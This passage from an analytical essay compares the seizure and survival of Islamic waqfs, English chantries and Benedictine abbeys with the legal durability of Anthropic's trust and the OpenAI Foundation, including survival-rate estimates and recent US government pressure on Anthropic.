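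This route closes when a human founder dies, but a company can exist indefinitely. If the law treats Anthropic as the LTBT's founder, as seems likely, the company and the trustees could agree to rewrite the trust's purpose for as long as Anthropic exists, unless the trust agreement forbids it. Each trustee would have a veto, because every serving fiduciary must agree and none has a duty to do so. But Anthropic is also one of the parties entitled to enforce the trust, so the same executives and directors would give its consent both as founder and as enforcer.

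An outside enforcer would be more valuable under the 2025 law than before, because that person's refusal would block any such change. Anthropic and the trustees could also amend the agreement to require the Court of Chancery's approval for a new purpose. Either measure would provide an independent decision-maker, as the judge was for waqfs.

According to the 2023 account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees could amend the trust agreement with the directors' consent until they gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, they needed the stockholders' consent.

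A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, but it is unclear whether they could change the trust's purpose as well as the rules for running it. Read literally, Delaware's cy-près statute allows a purpose to be altered only by a court order on the narrow grounds above or through the consent procedure, which would rule out a stockholder vote. But another section lets the terms of a trust override almost any general rule of trust law, and each provision is written to override the rest of the code. A court would have to decide which one prevails. The answer may matter little in practice, because stockholders who wanted to free the company from the trust could try to take away its votes without changing its purpose.

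### Does cy-près reach the OpenAI Foundation?

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so the traditional protections apply to it more fully. It is a corporation, not a trust, and its directors can amend its charter. But California's courts do not let a charitable corporation use an amendment to release property it already has from its original purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity that ran a Los Angeles hospital wanted to lease the building out and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics would have been a good use of the money, and perhaps a better one, but the court refused to let the charity abandon the hospital because its articles of incorporation had committed its assets to running one.

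By the same reasoning, the Foundation could not give its 26 percent of the company to an unrelated cause just by rewriting its charter. If its purpose failed, a court could direct those very valuable shares to a similar charity, whereas Anthropic's trust has nothing of comparable value to redirect.

Cy-près gives a judge control over changes of purpose, but a purpose as broad as benefiting all of humanity seldom needs to change because it can hardly fail. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* uses the example of a donor who gives money to cure the Zika virus. Once scientists find a cure, the purpose is complete, and the charity can ask for a new one. OpenAI could one day announce that it had built artificial general intelligence, but nobody could show that the benefits to humanity were complete. The mission also covers many kinds of work. The Foundation's first large commitment, $25 billion announced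 in October 2025, was for health and curing diseases as well as for making society more resilient to AI. A trustee with a narrower purpose might have had to ask a court for permission to fund medical research, while the Foundation's directors only had to decide that it was one way AI benefits humanity.

OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization came closer to deviation, because it kept the stated mission and changed the form of the property that served it. Attorney General Bonta defended it in those terms in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's original restructuring plan and then the revised one, and had secured concessions to keep the charitable assets in use for their intended purpose.

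As with the Barnes Foundation, the people providing the money helped to decide what counted as practicable. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had agreed in 2025 to put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, but could cut the amount if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. A judge hearing a petition for deviation would have asked whether OpenAI could have raised enough money without giving up the nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap, and opponents could have called witnesses to testify that it could. The attorneys general may have asked the same question, but their negotiations with the company were private.

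## Why did states seize waqfs?

A ruler could change the law for all endowments at once, while judges changed them one at a time. Muslim rulers had the soldiers to seize waqf property and were often short of money, yet from the eighth century to the eighteenth they seized it only occasionally, and often gave it back. The reasons they held back help explain why later governments took so much.

### The bargain between rulers and owners

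Kuran traces the waqf to the officials of the Umayyad and Abbasid caliphs. The caliphs paid these men largely in land, and could dismiss, dispossess or execute them because of a rumour. Officials had little reason to believe a caliph who promised to leave their estates alone, because he could break the promise whenever he needed money. In Kuran's theory, the waqf made the promise credible. Muslims regarded endowed property as sacred, so a ruler who seized it looked impious and risked his legitimacy.

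Suppose an official's estate earns 1,000 coins a year, and he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the ruler will seize it. Over twenty years he can expect about 7,900 coins. Now suppose he turns the estate into a waqf that spends 300 coins a year on a public fountain, and this cuts the risk to one in a hundred. He can then expect about 12,600 coins for himself over the same period, and the neighbourhood gets water. The ruler gives up a possible windfall, but he no longer has to pay for the fountain, and his officials serve him more willingly.

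Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, adds that the rules of the waqf fit this theory. At first only land and buildings could be endowed, which suited officials and left out merchants, whose wealth was in goods and coin. Founders ordinarily had to be Muslim, as most officials were. Jews and Christians could freely form Islamic business partnerships, but these held money only for a short venture and did not protect it from confiscation. Waqfs also protected rulers' own families in case of a palace coup.

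No document records such a bargain. Kuran infers it from who gained, and founders had other motives, including piety, status and a wish to win political followers. The theory's main prediction, that rulers would have much to lose by seizing waqfs, is easier to check.

In the two and a half centuries before 1517, at least six Mamluk sultans of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs, but judges largely defeated them. Sultan Barquq, who reigned in the 1380s and 1390s, wanted the land back. He complained to the religious scholars that the spread of endowments had "weakened the army of the Muslims" (Fuess 2020). In the 1390s he set up an office to manage the income he himself received from royal waqfs.

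Rulers could get around a waqf's protection by claiming that the founder had never owned the property, which would make the waqf invalid. Sultan Faraj used this argument to take over Jamal al-Din's college in Cairo. Officials tried to evade the ownership rule by endowing land they had taken from the state or from other people, hoping that its new sacred status would stop anyone from asking where it came from.

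### Who gained from Istanbul's waqfs?

If founders gained security by providing public services, the amount of service they provided matters. Adıgüzel and Kuran studied 2,394 deeds from Istanbul, dated between 1453 and 1923. Nearly half came from randomly chosen neighbourhoods in a 1600 census of the city's waqfs, and most of the rest came from randomly selected court registers. They left out "state waqfs", which members of the ruling family and top officials founded through a separate procedure. Istanbul had about 450 of these and some 17,500 ordinary waqfs.

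The table shows what trustees had to pay for first under the deeds. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a waqf could have several purposes.

| First purpose | Share of deeds |
|---|---|
| Supporting the founder | 55% |
| Supporting the founder's relatives | 19% |
| Prayers, usually for the souls of the founder and family | 28% |
| Religious services for the living, such as lighting a mosque | 28% |
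| Other services, mostly water | 11% |
| Education | 8% |
| Helping the poor | 6% at most |

About two-thirds of the waqfs supported the founder, the founder's relatives or both. (The study gives 67.3 percent in one place and 64.5 in another.) Dilgüşa Hatun's deed of 1672 is typical. She endowed 400 silver kuruş for the trustee to lend out. The return would support her for life and then pay for prayers for her soul and her relatives' souls. Poor Muslims would benefit only if those instructions became impossible to carry out.

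Many deeds named the poor of Medina as the last beneficiaries, but little money reached them. Waqfs often lost their property before then, and powerful people in Medina took much of the money that did arrive. Even the 6 percent figure is too high, because judges counted all clerics, including rich ones, as "the poor". Fountains served everybody, but founders often placed them near their own houses and ran pipes indoors.

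People in insecure positions were especially likely to use a waqf as a shelter. Converts to Islam, whom their neighbours often distrusted, and women of low status both favoured waqfs that supported themselves. This supports Kuran's account of why people founded waqfs. The richest men also used waqfs as a shelter. High officials and other men of the top rank made up well under 1 percent of the city's population but founded 18 percent of its ordinary waqfs.

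The study counts deeds, not money, and leaves out the largest charities, such as the sultans' soup kitchens, so it can't show that waqfs as a whole did little for the poor. Still, its findings make it hard to accept Abdur-Rashid's view that waqfs made extreme poverty rare. They also mean that when a government closed an ordinary waqf, few people outside the founder's family lost anything they depended on.

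### Registering and inspecting

A state that wanted waqf property first had to find out what property existed and who could prove a right to it. In the 1470s Sultan Mehmed II took over scores of waqfs and turned hundreds of their villages into state property to pay for his army and building works. Historians disagree about his aims. Çam (2022) reports in *II. Mehmed Devrinde Bolu Sancağı’nda Nesh Edilen Vakıflar* that Bistra Cvetkova saw the seizures as an attack on the landed aristocracy, while Nicoara Beldiceanu, who dated their start to 1476, stressed the state's need for money and troops.

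The fury of the families and dervishes who lost income influenced the struggle for the throne after Mehmed died in 1481. The winner, his son Bayezid II, gave the property back. Özel (1999), in *Limits of the almighty*, doubts that the seizures ever changed much. He checked a tax register from Amasya, in northern Anatolia, and found that Mehmed had redirected certain rights to revenue without changing who held or farmed the land. If he is right, Bayezid could reverse the policy so easily because he only had to send the money back to its former recipients.

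After conquering Egypt in 1517, the Ottomans were more methodical. They put waqfs under judges loyal to them and required each one to prove with documents that it was legitimate. Their 1525 legal code for Egypt provided for inspections, yearly accounts and copies of the ledgers for the palace, according to IslamicMarkets. A waqf whose deed had burned or rotted could lose its land even if the founder had done nothing wrong. Officials claimed much property this way but later reversed many of the annulments.

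Registration often protected waqfs from their own trustees, and it usually looked harmless. But a register also gave the government a list of property it could take, and a deadline for proving title put the burden of proof on the trustee rather than the state.

### Centralising the income

A government could take a waqf's income without taking title to its property. In Egypt under the Fatimid caliphs, about a thousand years ago, officials handed waqf revenues to the treasury and sold the right to collect them for 1.5 million dirhams. The buyer kept whatever he could collect. IslamicMarkets' *Centralization of the Waqf System* calls the result disastrous, because income fell until even the mosques went without repairs. The arrangement had collapsed by the late eleventh century.

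The Ottomans tried again on a larger scale in 1826, when Sultan Mahmud II created a Ministry of Imperial Waqfs. That year his troops destroyed the janissaries, the infantry corps that had helped to depose several earlier sultans. He also confiscated lodges belonging to the Bektashi dervishes, the religious order close to the janissaries. Öyük's *Revisiting the 1826 Bektaşi Purge* says historians have mostly attributed the confiscation to the state's need for money. Istanbul Tarihi's *The History of Waqfs and Their Administration* says the state created the ministry because it wanted to use the waqfs' wealth for its own purposes, though it also mentions falling income, corruption within the waqfs and new ideas about government from the West.

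Waqfs' largest loss came through tax collection, according to IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Centralization*. Farmers on many waqf lands had paid their dues to the trustee. From the 1830s, treasury officials collected them instead, and by 1847 they did so throughout the empire. The treasury was supposed to return a share to the waqfs, but it had stopped paying regularly by 1845, and twenty years later it was still paying late or in part.

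The state said it created the ministry because trustees were dishonest. But two successive ministers could not work out how much revenue the waqfs had, and researchers have identified 94 officials who embezzled waqf money in 1853 alone. The endowments also paid the salaries of hundreds of ministry employees, although most waqfs still had their own trustees. Unlike a dishonest trustee, who could ruin only one waqf, an official in Istanbul could steal from thousands.

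The state also used waqf money to finance its own projects. The ministry had to pay for a factory that made yarn for army uniforms and navy sails, and cover its losses. Later it supplied land and lines for a tramway on the Asian side of Istanbul and bought shares worth 468,220 liras, while the public bought 22,000 liras' worth. When the city took over the tramway company in 1941, it paid 200,000 liras for the waqf administration's shares, over fifteen years without interest.

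One transfer did serve the founders' purposes. In 1882 the government gave the income of waqfs for education to the Ministry of Education, and thirty years later this money still paid 80 percent of primary teachers' salaries. The schools became part of a system that could open new classes where children lived, but they lost an income that no minister could legally spend on anything else.

### Replacing property with stipends

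Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt from 1805 to 1848, went further and took the land itself. In 1809 he taxed endowed farmland that had been exempt and ordered his officials to examine the titles. Umar Makram, the leader of the Prophet's descendants in Cairo, organised opposition. Muhammad Ali exiled him, with the support of several other leading scholars. One of them received trusteeships that Makram had held.

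Surveyors then measured the farmland, and by about 1814 the government had taken most of what mosques, schools and their trustees held. Muhammad Ali promised to maintain the mosques and pay the people who had lost income. In 1846 he banned new waqfs, though his successor lifted the ban.

When a state replaced a mosque's land revenue with a stipend, the mosque came to depend on the government for its income. The exchange seemed fair because a mosque that received 500 coins a year from the treasury instead of from a village was no worse off at first. But its income could no longer grow when the village prospered or prices rose, and it had nothing to sell or lease if the payments stopped. The recipients also had a reason to avoid annoying the official who paid them.

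France used the same method in Algeria. When its army took Algiers in July 1830, the commander promised in writing to respect the people's religion and property. Within months the new administration claimed the endowment for Mecca and Medina, which had sent alms to the two cities for generations, and then other religious endowments. Waqfs then owned about half the buildings in Algiers. Abdur-Rashid, quoting the legal historian Wael Hallaq, writes that the French treated the whole colony as public domain and confiscated the waqfs outright in 1844, leaving the administration to pay for mosques, schools and their staff. French law also stopped waqf status from voiding a sale to a European, so settlers could buy land that its Muslim founders had meant never to be sold.

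The French had no reason to fear looking impious to Muslims, so the bargain in Kuran's theory did not restrain them. Muslim reformers risked more by looking impious, which may be why they usually described each step toward seizing waqfs as better management.

### Abolition

On 3 March 1924 Turkey's parliament abolished the ministry responsible for waqfs and Islamic law. A General Directorate of Waqfs under the prime minister took over the endowments. Parliament also gave waqf schools to the Ministry of Education and abolished the caliphate that day. Local authorities then took over the waterworks and later the cemeteries, and in 1925 the government closed the dervish lodges.

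In 1937 the Turkish prime minister's office ordered the directorate to speed up the liquidation of the waqf property it was supposed to look after. The state nationalised waqf forests in 1945, including one of 140 square kilometres near Istanbul. Waqfs also lost about 74 square kilometres to land reform between 1947 and 1964, more than half of all the land the programme expropriated. Auctioneers sold waqf buildings, including some mosques, according to IslamicMarkets' *Waqfs During The Turkish Republic*. In 1954 the government abolished the remaining cash waqfs and used their capital to set up a bank.

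People founded few new endowments after the seizures, only 56 in Istanbul in about forty years. After a 1967 law restored the name "waqf" and offered tax exemptions, founders created 1,646 there by 2012. Istanbul Tarihi attributes the earlier reluctance partly to the psychological effect of the seizures, while the legal historian Hüseyin Hatemi blames Turkey's poverty after its war of independence. In either case, owners had learned that the state might not respect an endowment.

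Egypt and Tunisia treated family and charitable waqfs differently. In September 1952, two months after army officers overthrew Egypt's king, the new government abolished family waqfs and divided the property among the people entitled to its income. The next year it gave its waqf ministry control of most charitable waqfs and the power to spend their income on purposes the founders had not chosen. Kuran reports that by the 2010s Egyptians were founding no more than ten waqfs a year, mostly for mosques and burials.

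Tunisia abolished its public waqfs in 1956, the year it became independent from France, and its private and mixed ones in 1957. The state took over the public endowments' property and the work they had paid for. Abolition also helped President Habib Bourguiba weaken a conservative rival, the scholars of the Zaytuna mosque in Tunis, whom endowments had supported. The property of the family waqfs went to private owners, some of whom were glad they could finally sell it.

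### England's monasteries and chantries

England went through all five steps in a few years. In 1535 Henry VIII's commissioners recorded the income of every church institution, and other agents inspected the monasteries and reported scandals. In 1536 Parliament closed the smaller houses, those with incomes below £200 a year. A new office, the Court of Augmentations, managed the seized property. Most monks and nuns received pensions, though the nuns' were often too small to live on. The last abbey surrendered in 1540, and by then more than 800 houses had closed.

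The Crown next took the chantries, which were endowments that paid priests to pray for their founders' souls, much as many of Istanbul's waqfs did. Parliament let Henry take them in 1545, citing the cost of his wars. After he died, Parliament passed an act in 1547 that took them all, this time on the religious ground that prayers could not help the dead, as the new Protestant government held. It also promised money for schools and the poor, but only part of it was paid.

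When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary became queen in 1553, she wanted to bring back the monasteries, as Bayezid had returned the property his father Mehmed seized, but she managed to refound only a handful. The Crown had sold most of the land, and the nobles and gentry who had bought it sat in Parliament. In 1554 the pope's representative agreed to let them keep it. Bayezid could return what Mehmed had taken because the state still held it, whereas in England thousands of private owners had a reason to defend the seizure.

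The comparison also helps test whether waqfs were vulnerable because they were small and isolated. Monasteries were corporations that owned property in their own names, and they belonged to an international church. In the autumn of 1536, tens of thousands of people in northern England revolted, partly to defend the monasteries. Henry negotiated, waited for the rebels to go home and later executed their leaders.

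### India's Waqf (Amendment) Act 2025

Waqfs remain a political issue in India, where official records list about 870,000 waqf properties. The Waqf (Amendment) Act, in force since April 2025, deals mainly with registration and title. It ended recognition of new "waqfs by user", property treated as waqf without a deed because people have long used it as a mosque or graveyard. Nearly half the recorded properties were of this type. Waqfs by user that were already registered kept their status unless they were in dispute or the government claimed the land.

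The Act also required trustees to enter existing waqfs on a central website within six months. A senior official would decide whether a property belonged to the government, and the state could stop treating it as a waqf during the inquiry. A founder had to show that they had practised Islam for at least five years. Non-Muslims gained seats on the boards that supervise waqfs.

The government argued that the boards had been corrupt and had claimed other people's land, and that better management would benefit women and poor Muslims. Opponents argued that old mosques seldom have deeds and that no other religion's endowments had to accept outsiders in this way. There was corruption in the boards, but the strongest argument is the opponents' point that the state would be judging its own claims, because an official who works for one party to a dispute should not decide it.

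The Supreme Court largely agreed on that point. In an interim order of 15 September 2025, it refused to suspend the whole Act, but it blocked the official's power to settle title and said that waqfs must keep their property until a tribunal or court had ruled. It suspended the five-year rule until the government wrote regulations, and limited non-Muslims to four of the 22 members of the national council and three of the eleven on a state board. It left in place the registration requirement and the end of waqf by user. In December 2025 the judges declined to extend the registration deadline for everyone and told trustees to apply to the tribunals individually. By then trustees had begun entries for about 517,000 properties. The Court left the Act's constitutionality for a final hearing.

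India has seized no waqfs under the Act, and registration alone may do no harm. But the Ottoman inspections in Egypt show that an endowment can lose its land because its trustee has poor records. Trustees of small village graveyards are the most likely to miss a deadline.

### Which explanation fits best?

Nearly every government that took waqf property needed money. Mehmed II had wars to pay for, as did Henry VIII when he seized England's monasteries. The Ottomans of the nineteenth century also had foreign lenders. When they sought a loan after the Crimean War, the British government asked in 1860 for the abolition of the waqf system, and Britain and France repeated the demand in 1867. But the Ottoman treasury had begun taking waqf revenue in the 1830s, before these demands. The Mamluk sultans needed money too, because they faced invasions, so need for money can't explain why they failed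 and later rulers succeeded.

Kuran puts more weight on lost legitimacy. As trustees and judges stripped waqfs of their assets through corrupt exchanges and leases, people became less willing to defend them, and reformers came to see them as obsolete. The Turkish nationalist Ziya Gökalp complained in a poem that the dead "control the reins of the living". This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because governments that wanted the property had reason to exaggerate the corruption. Adıgüzel and Kuran also found that Istanbul's waqf founders became, if anything, more likely to serve the poor in the nineteenth century.

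Rival services made seizure easier. People object strongly to losing something they already have, so closing a working school or fountain was risky. Once a city supplied the water, residents lost little when a waqf stopped doing so. This explanation fits Turkey in the 1920s, but not Egypt in 1814 or the Ottoman takeover of the 1830s, which came before modern city services. Abdur-Rashid quotes Charles MacFarlane, a British visitor to the Ottoman Empire, who found hospitals missing and mosques decaying after the government took over the waqfs.

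Finally, waqfs could not form coalitions. A trustee had no authority to spend money on politics or to join forces with other waqfs, and the beneficiaries had no vote or organisation. Among 1,544 waqf cases in seventeenth-century Istanbul court records, Kuran found 26 that accused a trustee of mismanagement, and a group of beneficiaries brought only one of them. The clergy, who controlled much waqf property, were better placed to resist. But Cansunar and Kuran (2019), in *Economic Harbingers of Political Modernization*, argue that wealth had been moving away from clerics and towards non-Muslims since the 1700s, so Ottoman leaders had less to fear from the clergy. Argun, in *Elite configurations and clusters of power*, likewise attributes the fate of Ottoman reforms before 1839 to conflict between elite groups.

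Rulers in every century had a financial motive, but large seizures lasted when no one was left who could reverse them, or when new owners had a stake in keeping the property. In most of these cases, the government had already beaten whoever could have stopped it. Mahmud II had destroyed the janissaries, France had conquered Algiers, Muhammad Ali had exiled Makram, and the Egyptian officers had removed the king. The English monasteries had allies and lost anyway, so relying on coalitions alone is risky.

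### What a government can do to an AI lab's trust

Anthropic's trust binds the company and its stockholders under Delaware law and Anthropic's charter, neither of which binds a government. Delaware could repeal its law on purpose trusts, and Congress could require a licence to train large models or nationalise the companies that train them.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, which protects stockholders well but does little for the mission. The trust's Class T share has no right to profits, so a court might value it at almost nothing, and the trust has no beneficiaries to compensate. England similarly gave pensions to many chantry priests but ended the prayers that the founders had paid for.

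The United States has put heavy pressure on Anthropic, though it has not tried to take the company or its trust. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply the Department of Defense under a contract worth up to $200 million. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts its products out of defence contracts. President Trump also told other federal agencies to stop using Claude.

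The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

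This resembled the pressure on waqfs in one respect. The government wanted Anthropic to drop a condition on how others could use what it supplied, and it used the legal category of supply-chain risk much as rulers used defective title. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning matters for any lab with a mission, because a company can keep its AI to a stated purpose only if it has some control over the AI after selling it. If such control counts as a danger, the government can penalise what the trust exists to protect.

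The differences from the waqf seizures are just as important. The government took no shares, money or models from Anthropic, which kept selling to everyone else and raised about $81 billion from the public in November. A waqf depended on a judge whom the sultan could dismiss, while Anthropic could sue in its own name before judges with lifetime appointments, and one court ruled against the government. Microsoft and employees of rival labs also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, a kind of joint action that waqf trustees had no authority to take.

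Rivals also made it easier for the government to pressure Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Trump's order, so the military could hold to its demands and still have advanced AI. Similarly, a city government that had its own water pipes could close a waqf's fountain and still supply water. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if the other leading labs had insisted on the same conditions.

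None of this pressure was directed at the trustees, and the government does not need to remove them. It can make the mission expensive to pursue and wait for the company's directors to decide that a contract matters more. The trustees could then replace the directors they appoint, but the trust's broad purpose does not settle whether they should, because directors could argue that working with an elected government is the responsible course. The trust agreement could require the trustees to vote, and to publish their reasons, before Anthropic drops a restriction on military use or surveillance at a government's request. This rule would not stop a government, but officials would know that the company could not drop the restriction quietly.

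## How long did waqfs last?

Many waqfs disappeared before governments took over the rest. Founders meant them to last forever, but few historians have checked how long they lasted. That requires following the same endowments through a city's records over several generations.

### Counting Bursa's cash waqfs

The best count comes from Cizakca's study of the registers of cash waqfs in Bursa. From about seventy volumes, he chose some roughly twenty years apart between 1555 and 1823 and recorded 2,688 listings. Sorting these by neighbourhood and date let him trace 761 separate waqfs from one register to another. Of these, 148 (19 percent) lasted more than a century, which was his threshold for calling a waqf perpetual.

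Survival here means that officials still listed the waqf. A typical entry gave its purpose, trustee, capital, yearly return and spending, so a listed waqf was usually active. But the entry does not prove that the money reached the people the founder intended.

Gaps in the records bias the figure in both directions. Clerks often left out a waqf's neighbourhood, and Cizakca treats 19 percent as a minimum because he could not trace those waqfs. Waqfs founded after 1723 also could not have lasted a century by the time the registers end. But a waqf that closed before a second register recorded it seems to have dropped out of the count, which makes the survival rate too high. If all 761 waqfs had already lasted twenty years when they entered the count, only about 13 percent of newly founded waqfs would have reached a hundred years. One in five is a fair middle estimate.

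An earlier study of Istanbul, by Ömer Barkan and Ekrem Ayverdi, is less useful. It compared three registers over 76 years, which is too short to test perpetuity. Cizakca also points out that a waqf missing from one register may have been recorded in another volume that has been lost.

Nobody has made a similar count for waqfs that owned land and buildings. Famous survivors such as Hurrem Sultan's kitchen in Jerusalem may not be typical, and *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* warns that a few great sultanic foundations reveal little about the average. Cizakca suspects that ordinary property waqfs were fragile too, since they faced fires, earthquakes, exhausted soil and tenants who refused to pay higher rents.

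Cizakca also looked for what the long-lived cash waqfs had in common. Of the 36 he sampled, 29 had increased their original capital by reinvesting income or receiving money from other waqfs. One waqf that helped residents of the Orhan Gazi neighbourhood pay their taxes earned 257.5 kuruş in 1785, spent 86.5 and added the other 171 to its capital. He concludes that growth helped waqfs survive. This is plausible, because a reserve covers bad loans, but a waqf that lasts a century also has more time to receive additions. A fair test would compare these 36 with waqfs that closed early.

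### German and Swiss abbeys

The closest Western comparison is *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008), which traced every known abbey of Benedictine monks in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The study ignored the years before 1000 and temporary closures, and counted an abbey that reopened after closing completely as a new one. The 150 abbeys counted this way lasted 463 years on average.

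| What happened to the abbey | Share of foundations |
|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 17% |
| Closed by outside events, mainly the Reformation and later secularisation | 53% |
| Closed through mismanagement | 13% |
| Lost through failures of control, including hostile takeovers | 7% |
| Became a collegiate church | 6% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |

Rost and colleagues used a stricter definition of survival than Cizakca did. They counted an abbey as ended when it became a collegiate church, whose members could own private property, even if it kept the same buildings and income. In Cizakca's Bursa count, a waqf that had drifted from its purpose still counted as surviving as long as officials listed it.

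The study attributes the abbeys' long lives to a written rule that monks could return to after bad periods, members' participation in decisions, and supervision by the wider order. It has no comparison group with weaker governance, so it can't prove this. The abbeys were also much richer than most cash waqfs, some of which had only fifty kuruş in capital. And internal and external causes are hard to separate, since Rost and colleagues concede that excessive wealth or a bad reputation may have helped turn rulers against the abbeys.

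### From a century to a single year

Converting these records into yearly failure rates makes them easier to compare. If a waqf has the same chance h of failing each year, its chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the share of waqfs left after t years is (1 − h)^t.

About a fifth of Bursa's waqfs lasted a century. If the same share of the surviving waqfs ended each year, that share was about 1.6 percent, since 0.984^100 ≈ 0.2. At that rate, 85 percent of waqfs would last a decade, and half would be gone after 43 years.

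The 150 abbeys lasted an average of 463 years, or about 69,000 years in total, with roughly 125 closures. That is a closure rate of 0.18 percent a year. The rate is only 0.06 percent a year for closures that Rost and colleagues blame on failures inside the abbey.

Two other estimates are rougher. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that nations have a 0.5 percent chance of ceasing to exist each year, and includes a guess that institutions built to last might face about the same risk. In *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, an online debate about leaving money to the distant future, the writer gwern cites an estimate that 99 percent of businesses and organisations die within a century, equivalent to 4.5 percent a year.

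| Estimate | Yearly failure rate | Left after 10 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Guess based on nations | 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Bursa cash waqfs | 1.6% | 85% | 72% | 20% |
| Businesses and organisations | 4.5% | 63% | 40% | 1% |

The formula assumes that every waqf is equally fragile, which is surely wrong. Suppose instead that two-thirds of Bursa's waqfs failed at a rate of 5 percent a year and the other third at 0.5 percent. About a fifth would still last a century, but only 72 percent would last a decade, compared with 85 percent under the formula. Young endowments may therefore be in more danger than the average rate suggests, and old ones are probably among the sturdier ones.

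### When one event ends thousands of waqfs

The economist Robin Hanson argued that money invested at 2 percent a year for 12,000 years would grow more than 10^100 times, so the investment would seem justified even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching future people. Gwern replied that an endowment with a 1 percent chance of surviving each century would have about a 10^-240 chance of surviving all 12,000 years. He pointed to the Islamic world, where few of the many thousands of perpetual waqfs survived.

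Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, objected that the closures were not independent. If a conquest or similar event had a 0.5 percent chance each year of destroying every endowment in a region, a single waqf would have a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If a founder split a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs, they would almost certainly all be gone after a thousand years. Someone who treated each as a separate test would then conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion, even though the yearly risk was still only 0.5 percent.

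Gwern answered that nobody had split real waqfs in this way. Real waqfs had separate managers, staff, tasks and property, and he thought any correlation between them would affect only how certain the percentage was. Trammell replied that the split was just an illustration, and that many closures with no survivors could be compatible with a low yearly rate.

Trammell is right that estimating the danger of a general seizure requires counting seizures, because ten thousand waqfs closed under one law provide a single observation. The abbeys faced two great shocks in about a thousand years, which suggests a rate of 0.2 percent a year. But with only two events, a standard 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.7 percent, and records of another thousand abbeys in the same region would not narrow it.

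But gwern is right that a danger shared by all waqfs still matters. A founder who creates a new waqf can't avoid a general seizure by hiring a better trustee. The Bursa figures also support him on ordinary failure. Four-fifths of the waqfs in the count lasted less than a century, and Mahmud II's waqf ministry can't have caused those failures, because the count ends in 1823, three years before he created it. The failures were not fully independent, since thousands of deeds had the same weakness, a fixed lending rate. But gwern's figure of 99 percent is too high for Bursa, where nearly 20 percent of waqfs lasted a century, compared with the 1 percent it implies.

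The two also disagreed about size. Gwern argued that large fortunes attract predators, citing the Catholic Church, which lost its English property after coming to own about a quarter of the country. If he is right, an endowment's yearly risk rises as it grows, and the record of small cash waqfs understates the danger to a body that controls one of the world's most valuable companies.

Correlation also matters within a single trust. Suppose each of five trustees has a 10 percent chance in any year of becoming too deferential to the company's executives. If their chances are independent, three or more will become too deferential in the same year less than 1 percent of the time. If all five always change together, because they respond to the same dinner, argument or crisis, the chance is 10 percent. A trust therefore gains much less from having five trustees if they have similar careers and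 get their information from the same executives.

### Surviving in law and surviving in purpose

A waqf could exist in law long after it had stopped doing what its founder wanted. Most survival figures don't reflect this, because changes of purpose are harder to find in the records than closures.

After the Ottoman treasury took over waqf revenue, the endowments continued to exist, but officials began to call the treasury's payments to them "aid" and cut them by three-quarters, according to Cizakca. A count of the waqfs that legally survived would not have shown this loss to their schools and mosques.

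Leases had a similar effect on individual buildings. A tenant who had paid a lump sum for a long lease could owe less than a hundredth of that sum in yearly rent, and laws of 1833 and 1867 made such leases easier to inherit. The buildings still belonged to the waqf, but for generations tenants owned them for most practical purposes. The Turkish republic eventually let tenants become full owners by paying compensation.

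The state also took control of the cash waqfs' money. In the early twentieth century the Ottoman waqf ministry used most of it to buy shares in a new bank and appointed most of the bank's directors. In 1954 the Turkish government pooled what was left into another bank. In 1676 a Bursa man named Mehmed Ali had endowed fifty kuruş for a yearly banquet for poor Muslims. If his waqf still existed in 1954, its capital survived as part of a bank rather than as a fund for the banquet.

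The work a waqf funded sometimes continued after the waqf ended. When Tunisia abolished its public waqfs, for example, the state took over the work they had paid for. A founder who cared only about that work might count this as a success.

The same confusion affects estimates for other institutions. One commenter on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* objected that many old institutions have lasted by changing their values completely. The Catholic Church today promotes quite different things from the eleventh-century Church. Gwern made a similar complaint about universities and foundations that last for generations while doing things their founders would have opposed.

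A waqf that abandons its purpose can also be counted as a failure. If a waqf has a 1.6 percent chance of closing each year, about 20 percent of waqfs would still be open after a century. If each also has a separate 1 percent annual chance of permanently abandoning its purpose, only 7 percent would be both open and serving that purpose. After a decade, the figures would be 85 and 77 percent. The 1 percent is invented, since nobody has measured how often waqfs abandoned their purposes. The Istanbul payrolls are evidence of partial drift, but they cover only three very large waqfs.

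OpenAI's nonprofit has survived as a legal entity since 2015, through the creation of its for-profit subsidiary and the 2025 recapitalization. Supporters think these changes preserved its purpose by funding it, while Elon Musk argued in court that they betrayed it. In a survival table, the nonprofit would count as a success whichever view is right.

### Which years matter for an AI lab?

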